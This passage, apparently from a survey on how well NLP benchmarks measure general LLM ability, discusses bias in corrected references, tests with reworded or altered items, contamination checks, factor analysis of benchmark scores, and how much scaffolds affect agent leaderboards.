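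Lenient scoring also favours the system its designers had in mind. Flex-UD, a metric designed by DECAP's makers, widened their pipeline's lead, and a reference made by correcting BiLingua Parser's output benefited only that parser. *MCI-SQL* (2026) presents a text-to-SQL system and the same team's corrected version of BIRD, which changes 412 items. The corrections may all be right, but a team that examines its own system's failures will notice the benchmark errors that hurt that system sooner than those that hurt its rivals.

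LLMs that help with the corrections can create a similar bias. *Benchmarking Text-to-Python against Text-to-SQL*, a 2026 comparison of two ways to query data, automatically accepted 1,193 of BIRD's 1,534 items because three LLMs agreed on them, and had experts review the rest. This procedure would miss an error that the annotators and all three models share. Like a review of disagreements alone, it is therefore more likely to find mistakes that lower LLMs' scores than mistakes that raise them.

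Organisers of a shared task could avoid most of these biases by pooling all entrants' answers, removing the systems' names and asking outside experts which answers are acceptable. The experts would also need to check a random sample of the answers on which all the systems match the reference. The organisers should rescore the systems only after these checks, using the same enlarged reference for all of them.

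## Tests with altered or newly written items

Researchers alter test items or write new ones and see how the score changes, to look for two problems that correcting reference labels does not address. The model may have been trained on the test sentences and their labels, or it may find the right answers through some quirk in how people wrote the test.

The expected score depends on how the items were changed. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a system that relied on the meaning should still answer correctly. Deleting every noun removes information a reader needs to answer, so a high score is suspicious. A model should do about as well on new items as on old items of the same kind, unless it was trained on the old ones.

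Two tests of school arithmetic made this method well known in 2024. GSM1k consisted of new problems in the style of GSM8K, and GSM-Symbolic changed the names and numbers in existing GSM8K problems. Many models scored lower on these tests than on GSM8K, though the strongest lost little on GSM1k. Models have since improved so much at mathematics that these results are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

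### Pronoun puzzles and ordinary pronouns

The Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC) consists of paired sentences such as "Jim yelled at Kevin because he was so upset" and "Jim comforted Kevin because he was so upset". Changing the verb changes who "he" refers to, so a reader has to know why people yell at or comfort each other. Researchers therefore considered these pronouns harder to resolve than ordinary ones, and expected a system that could resolve them to do well on ordinary pronouns too.

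Porada and Cheung (2024), in *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, turned this expectation into a testable claim, and the experiment became a chapter of Porada's thesis. Let $U(\theta, C)$ be the score of system $\theta$ on a challenge set $C$, and let $D$ be another dataset for the same task. For any two systems $\theta$ and $\phi$, the claim is

$$U(\theta, C) > U(\phi, C) \implies U(\theta, D) > U(\phi, D)$$

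The study put 11 datasets into one format. Each item has a passage, a pronoun and two candidates for what the pronoun refers to, one of them correct, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Six datasets contain pronouns from existing texts, and five contain Winograd-style puzzles.

The claim held in a first comparison, in which Llama 3.1 8B, prompted without examples, generally beat an older rule-based program on both kinds of dataset, although its accuracy varied across four prompts. The claim failed when the larger Llama 3.1 70B was compared with Maverick, a strong supervised system trained on OntoNotes. The prompt for the 70B model contained 32 solved examples and a plain question about what the pronoun refers to. The table gives accuracy in per cent and omits the smallest dataset, which has 80 items.

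| Dataset | Source of the items | Maverick | Llama 3.1 70B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | News, conversation, web | 96 | 87 | 93 |
| OntoGUM | Other genres | 90 | 84 | 90 |
| PreCo | English exams | 94 | 88 | 95 |
| ARRAU | News, conversation | 90 | 87 | 91 |
| GAP | Wikipedia | 88 | 77 | 91 |
| KnowRef | Altered forum posts | 87 | 73 | 77 |
| DPR | Puzzles | 78 | 82 | 85 |
| SuperGLUE WSC | Puzzles | 73 | 77 | 79 |
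| WSC 273 | Original puzzles | 71 | 82 | 84 |
| Winogrande, people only | Puzzles | 60 | 80 | 81 |

Llama leads by 4 to 20 points on four sets of puzzles, and Maverick leads by 3 to 11 points on the five sets of natural text. KnowRef counts as a puzzle set, but it consists of altered versions of real forum posts, which may be why Maverick leads there.

The puzzles are harder than natural text for both systems. On natural text, Maverick averages about 92% and Llama 85%. On the four puzzle sets where Llama scored higher, Maverick averages 70% and Llama 80%. It was a mistake to assume that the system that does better on hard items also does better on easier ones.

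Maverick's training data explains part of its lead. The OntoNotes test shares much of its vocabulary with the training set, and a version of Maverick trained on PreCo instead got 71% on OntoNotes, 16 points below Llama. But the standard version also beat Llama on PreCo, ARRAU and GAP, which it had not trained on. Knowledge of conventions should matter less here than in an ordinary coreference test, because both systems received the candidates and didn't have to decide which expressions to mark.

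### Why the ranking changed

One possible explanation is that Llama neglects simple clues such as gender and number, which never help with a Winograd puzzle but often help with ordinary pronouns. Porada tested this on ARRAU by stating the clues in the prompt, for instance that the grammatical gender of "Jim" is male. Accuracy was 86% without them, 87% with gender, 85% with number and 84% with the distance between the expressions. Accuracy rose to 99% when the prompt revealed the answer, so the model could use statements of this kind. Neglect of simple clues is therefore an unlikely explanation.

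Porada suggests another explanation, which remains untested. Anyone can solve a Winograd puzzle by replacing the pronoun with each name and asking which sentence sounds likelier. "Jim yelled at Kevin because Jim was so upset" sounds likelier than "Jim yelled at Kevin because Kevin was so upset." Language models are trained to make this sort of judgement, because they learn by predicting likely text. With ordinary pronouns, the likeliest substitute may not be the person the writer means.

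The combined system uses Maverick's answer if Maverick links the pronoun to more than one other expression, and Llama's answer otherwise. It matches or beats both systems on eight of the ten datasets. This suggests that Maverick is better at following someone whom a text mentions repeatedly, and that Llama is better at working out who a pronoun refers to when the text has few other mentions of that person. A one-sentence puzzle usually mentions each person once before the pronoun, which suits Llama.

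Contamination does not convincingly explain Llama's lead. Porada cites an estimate that up to 30% of WSC items may appear in the training data of Llama and similar models, but estimates for Winogrande, where Llama's lead is largest, are close to zero.

A record set by either system could therefore have been misleading. A team that tested only on puzzles would have concluded that prompting had overtaken supervised coreference systems, and it would have missed what Llama does better if it had tested only on OntoNotes.

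### The same puzzles in other words

WinoGrande, a large collection of Winograd-style puzzles, uses a blank instead of a pronoun. In *WinoWhat*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) reworded its validation set so that the blank always comes last. For example, "Ann lent Sue a coat because _ was cold" could become "Ann lent Sue a coat, and the one who was cold was _". They had five LLMs draft the new versions, then chose the best draft of each by hand and corrected it where necessary. They also reworded 100 WinoGrande test items, whose answers are not public, and 100 items from the original WSC.

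All ten models in their main experiment did worse on the reworded validation set. These are the average accuracies:

| Items | Original wording | New wording | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande validation set | 68.7% | 59.4% | 9.3 points |
| WinoGrande test sample | 67.9% | 58.5% | 9.4 points |
| WSC sample | 81.9% | 58.0% | 23.9 points |

Scores drop much more on the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), whose items have circulated online since 2012. The public training dataset RedPajama contains 58% of them. The larger drop fits the idea that models remember these items, although a higher starting score also leaves more room to fall.

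Memorization can't explain the drop on WinoGrande. The Pythia models' training data contains none of the benchmark's validation items, yet the largest Pythia model fell from 63% to 52%. The RedPajama dataset contains 22 of them, and models trained on it did not do significantly better on those, though 22 items are too few to rule out an effect.

A change in scoring may explain the drop. For the original sentences, the scorer inserts each name and checks which one makes the words after the blank more probable. In the new versions nothing follows the blank, so the scorer compares the probabilities of the names themselves. Gevers and colleagues, who suggest this explanation, consider the second method a better measure of coreference. Because the wording and the scoring changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

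### Finding out whether a model has seen the test

The most direct way to check whether a model was trained on test items is to search its training data for them. This works only if the data is public, and it misses paraphrases and translations. When the data isn't public, researchers look for indirect signs, such as unusually high probabilities for the rarest words in a test sentence or an ability to fill in hidden words.

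Treebanks raise an additional difficulty because a model may have seen a sentence without its parse. Matsuda, Ma and Asahara (2025), in *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format*, ran two checks for prior knowledge of the parses in the UD English Web Treebank. In the first, several LLMs tagged parts of speech well almost as soon as fine-tuning began but learned heads and relations gradually. In the second, adding the test set to the training data raised LAS by 2.3 to 5.2 points, which left less reason to think that the models already knew the answers.

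They conclude that the models had probably seen the part-of-speech tags before but not the heads and relations. The evidence is stronger against near-perfect recall of the parses than against partial exposure. A model that had seen the treebank once, among trillions of other words, might still learn gradually and gain from seeing the test set again.

*Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025) instead uses word probabilities to check whether Llama-8B had already seen the sentences in three treebanks that group words into phrases. It compares them with Wikipedia sentences that the model had very probably seen. The probabilities differed in the direction that the paper takes as a sign of unfamiliar text. But some kinds of text are more predictable than others whether or not a model has seen them, and the check doesn't cover the trees.

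*LingGym* (2025) is a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions based on grammar books for a range of languages. Given only a raw sentence in the language, every model beat the 25% expected by chance. The paper takes this as a sign that the models had seen some of the language in training, since the books are freely available online, but clues in the answer options could produce the same result. Accuracy was still far from perfect, so any help from memory was limited.

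For coreference, Porada reports that a public database of contamination findings lists OntoNotes, OntoGUM and GAP as almost uncontaminated, and that ARRAU is not publicly distributed. The database covers only training data that someone has been able to examine, so it offers less assurance about commercial models released since.

### Shortcuts rather than memory

The most informative of these experiments concerns natural language inference, the three-way task of e-SNLI, in which a system judges how one sentence (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise). In MNLI, the best-known benchmark, paid writers produced the hypotheses and often used words such as "not" and "never" in contradictions. A simple classifier that never sees the premise gets 54% right, compared with 33% for guessing. Writers for a later benchmark, ANLI, were asked to fool strong models in an attempt to remove such cues.

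Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed every noun from both benchmarks and measured how much of its performance above chance each system kept:

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{altered}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s$ is the score and $c$ is the score expected by chance. A system that falls from 90% to 67% on a three-way choice keeps about 60% of its margin above chance.

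Seven LLMs and the supervised encoder RoBERTa, all answering without reasoning first, kept 36 to 72% on MNLI but only 14 to 29% on ANLI. Memorization would produce the opposite pattern, because one public training collection contains over 70% of the premises in ANLI's first two rounds but only 21% of those in MNLI. Within each benchmark, items with a premise in that collection lost about as much as items without one.

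Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made 368 new items in late 2026 to be certain that no model had seen them. The premises came from recent Wikipedia text. For most items, two LLMs that were not being tested wrote the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid its cues. Volunteers labelled every item without seeing the intended answer.

| Version of the new items | MNLI style | Without cues |
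|---|---|---|
| Full text, accuracy | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Nouns removed, performance kept | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs left, performance kept | 42–59% | 62–74% |

With nouns deleted from the text, all eight LLMs kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items than on the items without cues. With words like "not" deleted instead, the seven models tested did better on the items without cues. This reversal is strong evidence that the models use the cues. But they hardly need them, because with the full text they get at least 93% right on unseen items that lack the best-known cues.

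The high accuracy calls for some caution because two choices probably made the items easier. LLMs wrote most of the hypotheses, and the team kept only items on which the volunteers, usually just one per item, chose the intended label. Even so, memorization can't explain the scores.

The same experiment shows that a benchmark can miss a general gain. On MNLI, Qwen3.8-27B scored 88.9% without task-specific training, only 1.1 points above RoBERTa's 87.8%. On ANLI, Qwen scored 75.2%, while a larger RoBERTa, trained on ANLI among other datasets, scored 56.1%. This comparison somewhat favors Qwen, because ANLI's writers were trying to fool models of RoBERTa's generation. But a 19-point lead over a model trained on ANLI itself is hard to attribute to labeling conventions.

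Prior knowledge is a third way a model can keep its score on an altered test. On BioASQ, a set of yes/no questions about biomedicine, models kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance when given no evidence passages. The questions contain no obvious cues, so the models probably knew many of the answers. That knowledge is useful, but it shouldn't raise scores on a test of reading comprehension.

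### Languages invented for the test

Researchers can also test whether a model can follow unfamiliar rules by inventing a language. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described several invented languages in ordinary English and asked models to write in them without showing any examples of correct output. They wanted to test the strong "stochastic parrot" view, on which LLMs only reproduce surface patterns such as which words tend to occur together. Those patterns make correct output in the invented languages improbable.

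They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, the base version of Llama 3 70B, and Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off, collecting 50 outputs per set-up for each set of rules. In the easiest task, the prompt listed pairs of letters that are rare in English. The models had to write an ordinary English story despite the list in one version, and a story in a language built from those pairs in another. If models just copied from their prompts, both versions should have produced many rare pairs. The table gives the median share of letter pairs in the output that were on the list, after the team removed commentary and other extra text.

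| Model | No list, ordinary story | List, ordinary story | List, new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3, reasoning on | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

These models gave clearly different results when told to use the pairs than when only shown them. Llama, the only model not further trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between the two versions that included the list.

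A second task required models to add an irrelevant verb, marked with "-qw", beside each main verb. When the rules also said that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, every model chose less similar pairs, even though neighbouring verbs in ordinary text usually belong to the same topic.

The hardest tasks were translations with an answer key. One language had about 15 rules for vocabulary, tense, word order and metaphor. All the models came closer to the key than random strings did. The other language had about 17 rules and used mostly digits and punctuation, so correct answers shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity measure from 0 to 1, Qwen with reasoning on had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0. Qwen occasionally matched the key exactly.

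Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight public training collections for 19 distinctive strings from the prompts and answers and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts. Nobody outside the companies can search the training data of GPT-4o or Qwen, but the models are very unlikely to have been trained on these particular rules.

The successes are good evidence that at least some LLMs can represent the content of an instruction and act on it even when surface patterns favour a different response. This supports the view that a prompted model can learn an annotation scheme by reading its guidelines. The successes don't show how reliably models do this, and Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that the ability exists.

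They nevertheless doubt standard benchmarks, because the same models, or closely related ones, score highly on them. OLMo 2 gets 85.6% on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, and GPT-4 gets 87.5% on WinoGrande. The researchers argue that abstraction from meaning is part of what people call reasoning, so models that struggle with it in their tests should not do so well on the benchmarks, unless the benchmarks fail to measure what they are meant to.

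This argument is weaker than the positive one. A person who reads well can still do badly on a cipher with 17 rules, and that would not show that reading tests are invalid. The poor scores show that the invented languages are hard. Casting doubt on a particular benchmark requires evidence about its own items, such as the cues in MNLI.

### How well the usual objections hold up

Defenders of the models often object that altered items are harder or less clear than the originals, and for several studies this objection has merit. When three annotators checked 100 of the reworded WinoGrande sentences, they unanimously accepted only 85. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found that two small models lost accuracy on reworded science questions, but the same models had written the paraphrases, so some of the new questions may have been faulty.

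*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tests six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in three wordings. One is a plain paraphrase. Another describes the subject of a question indirectly instead of naming it, so the model must first identify it. A lower score on that version could reflect this extra step rather than memorisation of the original questions.

Altering test items can also make a model favor one answer. With the nouns removed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI items. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance, but this rose to 49% when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for its preference for that answer.

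Difficulty can't explain the main result, though. If the items without cues were simply harder, models should have kept less of their performance on them than on the items with cues after both kinds of deletion. Instead, they kept less after one kind and more after the other.

Another objection is that people also do worse on altered items. WinoGrande reported 94% human accuracy on the original wording. The annotators who checked the new wording judged only whether each sentence was grammatical and ended in the blank, which is easier than solving it, so their judgments don't show how well people would do. When nouns are deleted, human failure counts against the models. Earlier research found that people often couldn't label such items at all, so a system that still answers correctly must be using something other than what a reader would use. The tests with invented languages used random strings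 as the comparison, so how a patient human would score is unknown.

The objection that failures disappear in the next generation of models has mixed support. The losses from rewording were measured in models released in 2024 or earlier, and larger models did not reliably lose less. In the Llama 2 family, the loss on WinoGrande shrank from 11 points in the smallest model to 8 in the largest, but in the Pythia family it grew from 1 point to 11. Reasoning seems to help more than size. Qwen did far better on the hardest invented language with its reasoning mode on, and Grok 4.7, the only model in the inference study that always reasons first, kept nearly as much of its performance on ANLI as on MNLI. On the new items, however, Grok also kept more of its performance when the cues were present.

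Porada's ranking may also be out of date, since Llama 3.1 70B is a 2024 model. By 2026 the best fine-tuned LLM in the coreference contest was within three points of the leading specialised system. That LLM was fine-tuned on the contest's labelled data, so its result doesn't show whether a newer model could match specialised systems on ordinary pronouns through prompting alone.

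## Statistics across many benchmarks

The experiments with altered items examine one task at a time. Another way to test whether a narrow score reflects a wider ability is to check, across many models and tasks, whether models that do well on one task also do well on the others. Psychologists have studied people this way since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones. He proposed that a single general intelligence, *g*, contributes to performance on all the tests.

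### From a table of scores to a hidden ability

The data form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers usually rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. In the simplest factor model, model $i$'s score on task $j$ is then

$$z_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + s_{ij}$$

Here $g_i$ is the general ability of model $i$, which nobody observes directly, and the loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly task $j$ depends on that ability. The term $s_{ij}$ covers everything specific to the model's performance on that task, including luck and knowledge of conventions. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another and to $g$, the correlation between two tasks is the product of their loadings.

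Suppose a large group of models has these correlations on four tasks (the numbers are invented):

| | Entity recognition | Question answering | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Entity recognition | | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Question answering | | | 0.72 |

The loading for parsing follows from three of them:

$$\lambda_{\text{parsing}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.42 \times 0.54}{0.63}} = 0.6$$

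The same calculation gives loadings of 0.7 for entity recognition, 0.9 for question answering and 0.8 for summarising. Together with the 0.6 for parsing, these loadings reproduce all six correlations, so one hidden ability is enough to explain the table. That ability accounts for 36% of the variation in parsing scores (0.6²) and 81% of the variation in question-answering scores (0.9²).

If another model from the same group scores one standard deviation above average on parsing, the best estimate of its general ability is 0.6 standard deviations above average. Its expected score on question answering is then 0.54 standard deviations above average (0.9 × 0.6). A score on one narrow task can therefore help predict scores on other tasks, though the expected advantage is smaller.

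A statistical model that fits the correlations may still be wrong about their cause. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary of test scores from *g* as a single capacity that produces them. Positive correlations also arise if the tests draw on overlapping samples of many small skills, as Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman. In language models, overlapping training data could have the same effect. The distinction makes little difference when predicting one score from another, but it is important for predicting what else will change when someone modifies a system.

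### How closely scores rise together

Scores on different tests are more closely correlated among language models than among people. A single component typically explains 40 to 60% of the variation in human test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 language models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer found positive correlations between every pair of eight benchmarks, averaging 0.82. For the 19 models with complete scores on five core benchmarks, one component explained 90% of the variation.

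Part of this is an effect of time, because later models score higher than early ones on all the benchmarks. When Krakauer looked at shorter periods on four benchmarks, the component's share of the variation fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024. This could mean that models are becoming more specialised, but the later group contains only four models, so the largest component would explain at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks were unrelated.

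The results also depend on which tests are used. *CogBattery* (2026), which compares models with people on tasks from cognitive psychology, reports that the largest component explains only 39% of the variation between models.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures of ability using the answers of more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. A structure with one general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark predicted held-out answers better than a general ability alone (0.95 against 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Separate abilities with no general one predicted the answers about as well but fitted the correlations between benchmarks worse. The factor equation therefore seems to need both the general and the benchmark-specific parts. A team that tunes a pipeline to one benchmark may be raising only the benchmark-specific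 part.

### Ability or size

Larger models tend to do better on nearly everything, so a "general ability" might be little more than a measure of size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this with 4,395 open models from the same leaderboard and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles on topics such as logic, sarcasm and dates. The average correlation between subtasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts. Size therefore explains some of the shared variation, but far from all of it.

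Kearns then built what the thesis calls a structured capabilities model. It combines factor analysis with scaling laws, the formulas that predict a model's performance from its size. Each hidden capability $k$ of model $j$ depends on the number of parameters, $n_j$, plus a remainder:

$$f_{kj} = w_k \log n_j + \epsilon_{kj}$$

The capabilities in turn determine the subtask scores, along with error specific to each subtask. Kearns also transformed the scores to allow for guessing and because a given improvement in ability adds fewer points near the top or bottom of the scale. The table shows how much of the variation shared between subtasks the largest factors explain in three versions.

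| Version | Largest factors |
|---|---|
| Ordinary factor analysis | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed scores, without size | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed scores, with size | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in ordinary factor analysis is a stand-in for size, and that including size shows it is an illusion. The middle row suggests a different explanation, because the dominant factor had already split when Kearns transformed the scores, and adding size changed almost nothing. The factors in this analysis may also correlate with one another, in which case a general ability could persist in those correlations. Measures that penalise complexity favour including size, while measures of fit alone slightly favour leaving it out.

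Kearns also tested whether the estimated capabilities predict performance on a new task. For each subtask, the statistical model estimated capabilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of scores to learn how the subtask depends on them, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that extracts capabilities without allowing for measurement error and 3.56 for predictions from language model size alone. The lead over the rival method isn't statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from a single subtask. But both methods did far better than size alone, which is good evidence that scores on some tasks contain information about scores on others beyond what a language model's size provides.

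### One scale for models and benchmarks

Few models have taken all the same tests, which makes long-term comparisons difficult. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and fitted the formula

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

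$C_m$ is a model's capability, $D_b$ is a benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The zero point of the capability and difficulty scale is the difficulty of the WinoGrande puzzles.

On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort has 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. On real benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predicted scores account for an average of 81% of the variation in actual scores.

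The scale also predicts models' time horizons, which are not in the table. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take humans. The scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to check.

A single number can't show what a model specialises in. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and worse on GeoBench, a test of identifying places from images. A separate analysis of nearly the same data found a second dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

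Ho and colleagues left out the many systems that other teams had built around models specifically for SWE-bench Verified. Such systems rarely have scores on other benchmarks, and a model heavily optimised for one benchmark would get an unrepresentative capability estimate. An LLM pipeline built for a parsing benchmark is this kind of system, so the scale is of little help in interpreting its record.

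### Where linguistic annotation fits in

The large tables also leave out the tasks on which LLM pipelines and supervised systems are usually compared. None of the 38 benchmarks used by Ho and colleagues, and none of the 19 subtasks used by Kearns, requires a system to produce a dependency parse, mark names or link coreferent mentions in a document. The closest tasks they include are puzzles about pronouns.

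Smaller studies give some idea of how linguistic tasks would fit. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) includes tests of grammar and inflection (changing a word's form to suit its role in a sentence). It reports no negative correlations between its tasks, and a correlation of 0.98 between inflection and defining words. These tests are about language, but they don't require models to apply an annotation scheme.

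In *Can LLMs Extract Frame-Semantic Arguments?*, Devasier, Mediratta and Li (2025) studied how well language models identify the parts of a sentence that fill roles in a situation. The situations and roles are defined in FrameNet, a large annotated collection. In "Your contribution to Goodwill", for example, "Your" is the donor and "to Goodwill" the recipient. They fine-tuned a dozen models on the same labelled sentences and compared the models' F1 on this task with their scores on general benchmarks, holding model size constant.

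| General benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with FrameNet F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 0.84 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 0.59 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Varied puzzles | 0.52 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.02 |
| IFEval | Following checkable instructions | −0.62 |

The correlation with MuSR gives some support to the view that the gains are general, because all the models had the same chance to learn FrameNet's conventions. But with at most 12 models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.6 to be statistically significant, and only MuSR's clearly does. The negative correlation with IFEval may be chance, or it may reflect a loss that the team also saw with Qwen 2.5, where the version already trained to follow instructions did worse after fine-tuning than the version without that training.

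### The case for a general gain

The best argument that pipeline records reflect general ability starts from these correlations. Models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and language rise together, and scores on one set of tasks predict scores on others. An LLM pipeline also tends to improve with a stronger backbone model, as DECAP did with each of its three. If general ability raises both the pipeline's score and the backbone's performance on other tasks, a higher parsing score is evidence of a better model.

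This argument works well when a new backbone produces the record, because the backbone is a language model much like those in the tables. Its expected gain on other tasks is positive but smaller than its gain in parsing, as in the four-task example.

### Why a better prompt is different

The argument fails when the gain comes from new prompts or extra steps around the same underlying model. The correlations come from comparing models that differ in size, training data and training methods. New prompts and extra steps change none of these, so the correlations don't show that the resulting gain on one benchmark will extend to others.

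In the four-task example, suppose a new prompt explains UD's rules and raises a model's parsing score by one standard deviation. The whole increase is in the specific part, $s$. General ability and question answering haven't changed. Someone who knew only the parsing score and applied the usual correlations would wrongly raise their estimate of general ability by 0.6 standard deviations. Someone who knew all four scores would raise it by only 0.11, because the other three had stayed the same.

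Models aren't an independent sample. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models, and Kearns adds that companies may release only the models that did well in internal tests. Both problems make correlations across models less certain, and even perfectly measured correlations would not show what happens when someone changes a prompt.

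Changing the prompt can greatly affect annotation scores. In *AfriSUD* (2026), a collection of treebanks for nine African languages, adding labelled examples to the prompt raised GPT-5.2's average LAS from 16.5 to 52.5 and that of the much smaller Gemma 3 12B from 2.9 to 33.9. Both gains were larger than the 19-point gap between the models when both had examples. In the FrameNet study, GPT-4o-mini's F1 rose from 0.34 to 0.47 when it gave its answers in a simple structured list instead of tagging the sentence. Switching to the larger GPT-4o added a similar amount, 0.12. The two gains would look the same on a leaderboard, but only the change of model gives a reason to expect better summaries.

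Some researchers have tried tuned prompts on other models to test whether the gains depend on the model a prompt was tuned for. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested 11 models on part of the inference benchmark ANLI and found that a prompt tuned for one model lowered the others' accuracy by an average of 1.4%. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports that, on four kinds of programming task, models gained an average of 3.5 points from their own tuned prompts and 1.3 points from prompts made for other models.

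Averages can hide large differences in how prompts affect other models. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the prompt that most improved the model it was tuned for made five of seven other models worse, while a prompt tuned for another model improved all seven. A prompt that helps many models probably contains useful advice about the task, but one that helps a single model may only correct for that model's tendencies. These experiments varied the model but not the task, so they do not show whether either prompt affects performance on other tasks.

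### A comparison that would separate the two

To separate the backbone model's gains from the pipeline's, researchers could score every combination of several backbones and several pipelines on the target task and on tasks the pipelines were not tuned for. The table shows a small invented example.

| Backbone | Set-up | Parsing (target) | Question answering (untuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | plain prompt | 40 | 60 |
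| Weak | pipeline | 60 | 60 |
| Strong | plain prompt | 55 | 80 |
| Strong | pipeline | 75 | 80 |

The record parsing score of 75 is 35 points above the starting point. The pipeline adds 20 of those points with either backbone but doesn't improve question answering. The stronger backbone adds the other 15 and also raises question answering by 20 points, so only the backbone's share of the record might reflect a general improvement.

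Researchers need to test several backbones because a pipeline might help only one of them, and several untuned tasks because scores on one could improve by chance. They also need to adapt the pipeline, since a prompt full of UD rules can't be used to answer questions about a story. They could keep its general design, such as its checking step, and replace the task instructions, which would test the pipeline's method. They could also give the backbone the finished parse as extra information and see whether it then answers better, which would test whether the pipeline's output is useful.

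### The nearest existing studies

Research on AI agents comes closest to this design. Agents use a model to carry out tasks such as browsing websites or fixing software. Researchers call the prompts, tools and control program around the model a scaffold, and it plays the same role as the steps around the backbone in an LLM pipeline.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nearly 30,000 runs from a public leaderboard, with 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. They asked how reliably each benchmark ranks the models themselves. On one benchmark, with $n_t$ tasks and $n_a$ scaffolds, their measure is

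$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{TM}}{n_t} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{MA}}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_e}{n_t n_a}}$$

The numerator is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. The other terms are the variance from some models suiting particular tasks, from some models suiting particular scaffolds, and from remaining noise. Adding tasks shrinks the task and noise terms, but only adding scaffolds shrinks the scaffold term, $\sigma^2_{MA}/n_a$.

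Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete systems, each a model with its scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models alone. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have added at most 0.10. A leaderboard can therefore be right about the best system but a poor guide to the best model. Spreading the same total number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the projected reliability for models from 0.44 to 0.75, which supports the view that general ability is best measured with varied tests.

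The data in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) have too many gaps to show whether a scaffold tuned for one benchmark helps on others. Each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. One general scaffold covers eight of the nine benchmarks, but many of the others are specific to a single benchmark. For example, one has prompts written for reproducing scientific results, and another has special commands for editing code.

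Two other studies each cover part of the design. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tests three models with each of four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing only the scaffold raised GPT-4o's score from 40% to 67%, a difference of four tasks. On the much larger SWE-bench leaderboard, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) estimates effects of similar size for scaffolds and models, with ranges of 38 and 48 points respectively. That estimate comes from fitting 16 free parameters to only 20 scores, and strong teams may have chosen both better models and better scaffolds. Neither study includes an untuned task.

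*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tests the most complete set of combinations, drawn from six models, four scaffolds and four benchmarks, though some are missing. The variation in a scaffold's effect between benchmarks was about three times as large as its average effect, although both were small. A scaffold's effect on one benchmark was therefore a poor guide to its effect on another. But these benchmarks measure safe behaviour, so the result may not hold for language tasks.

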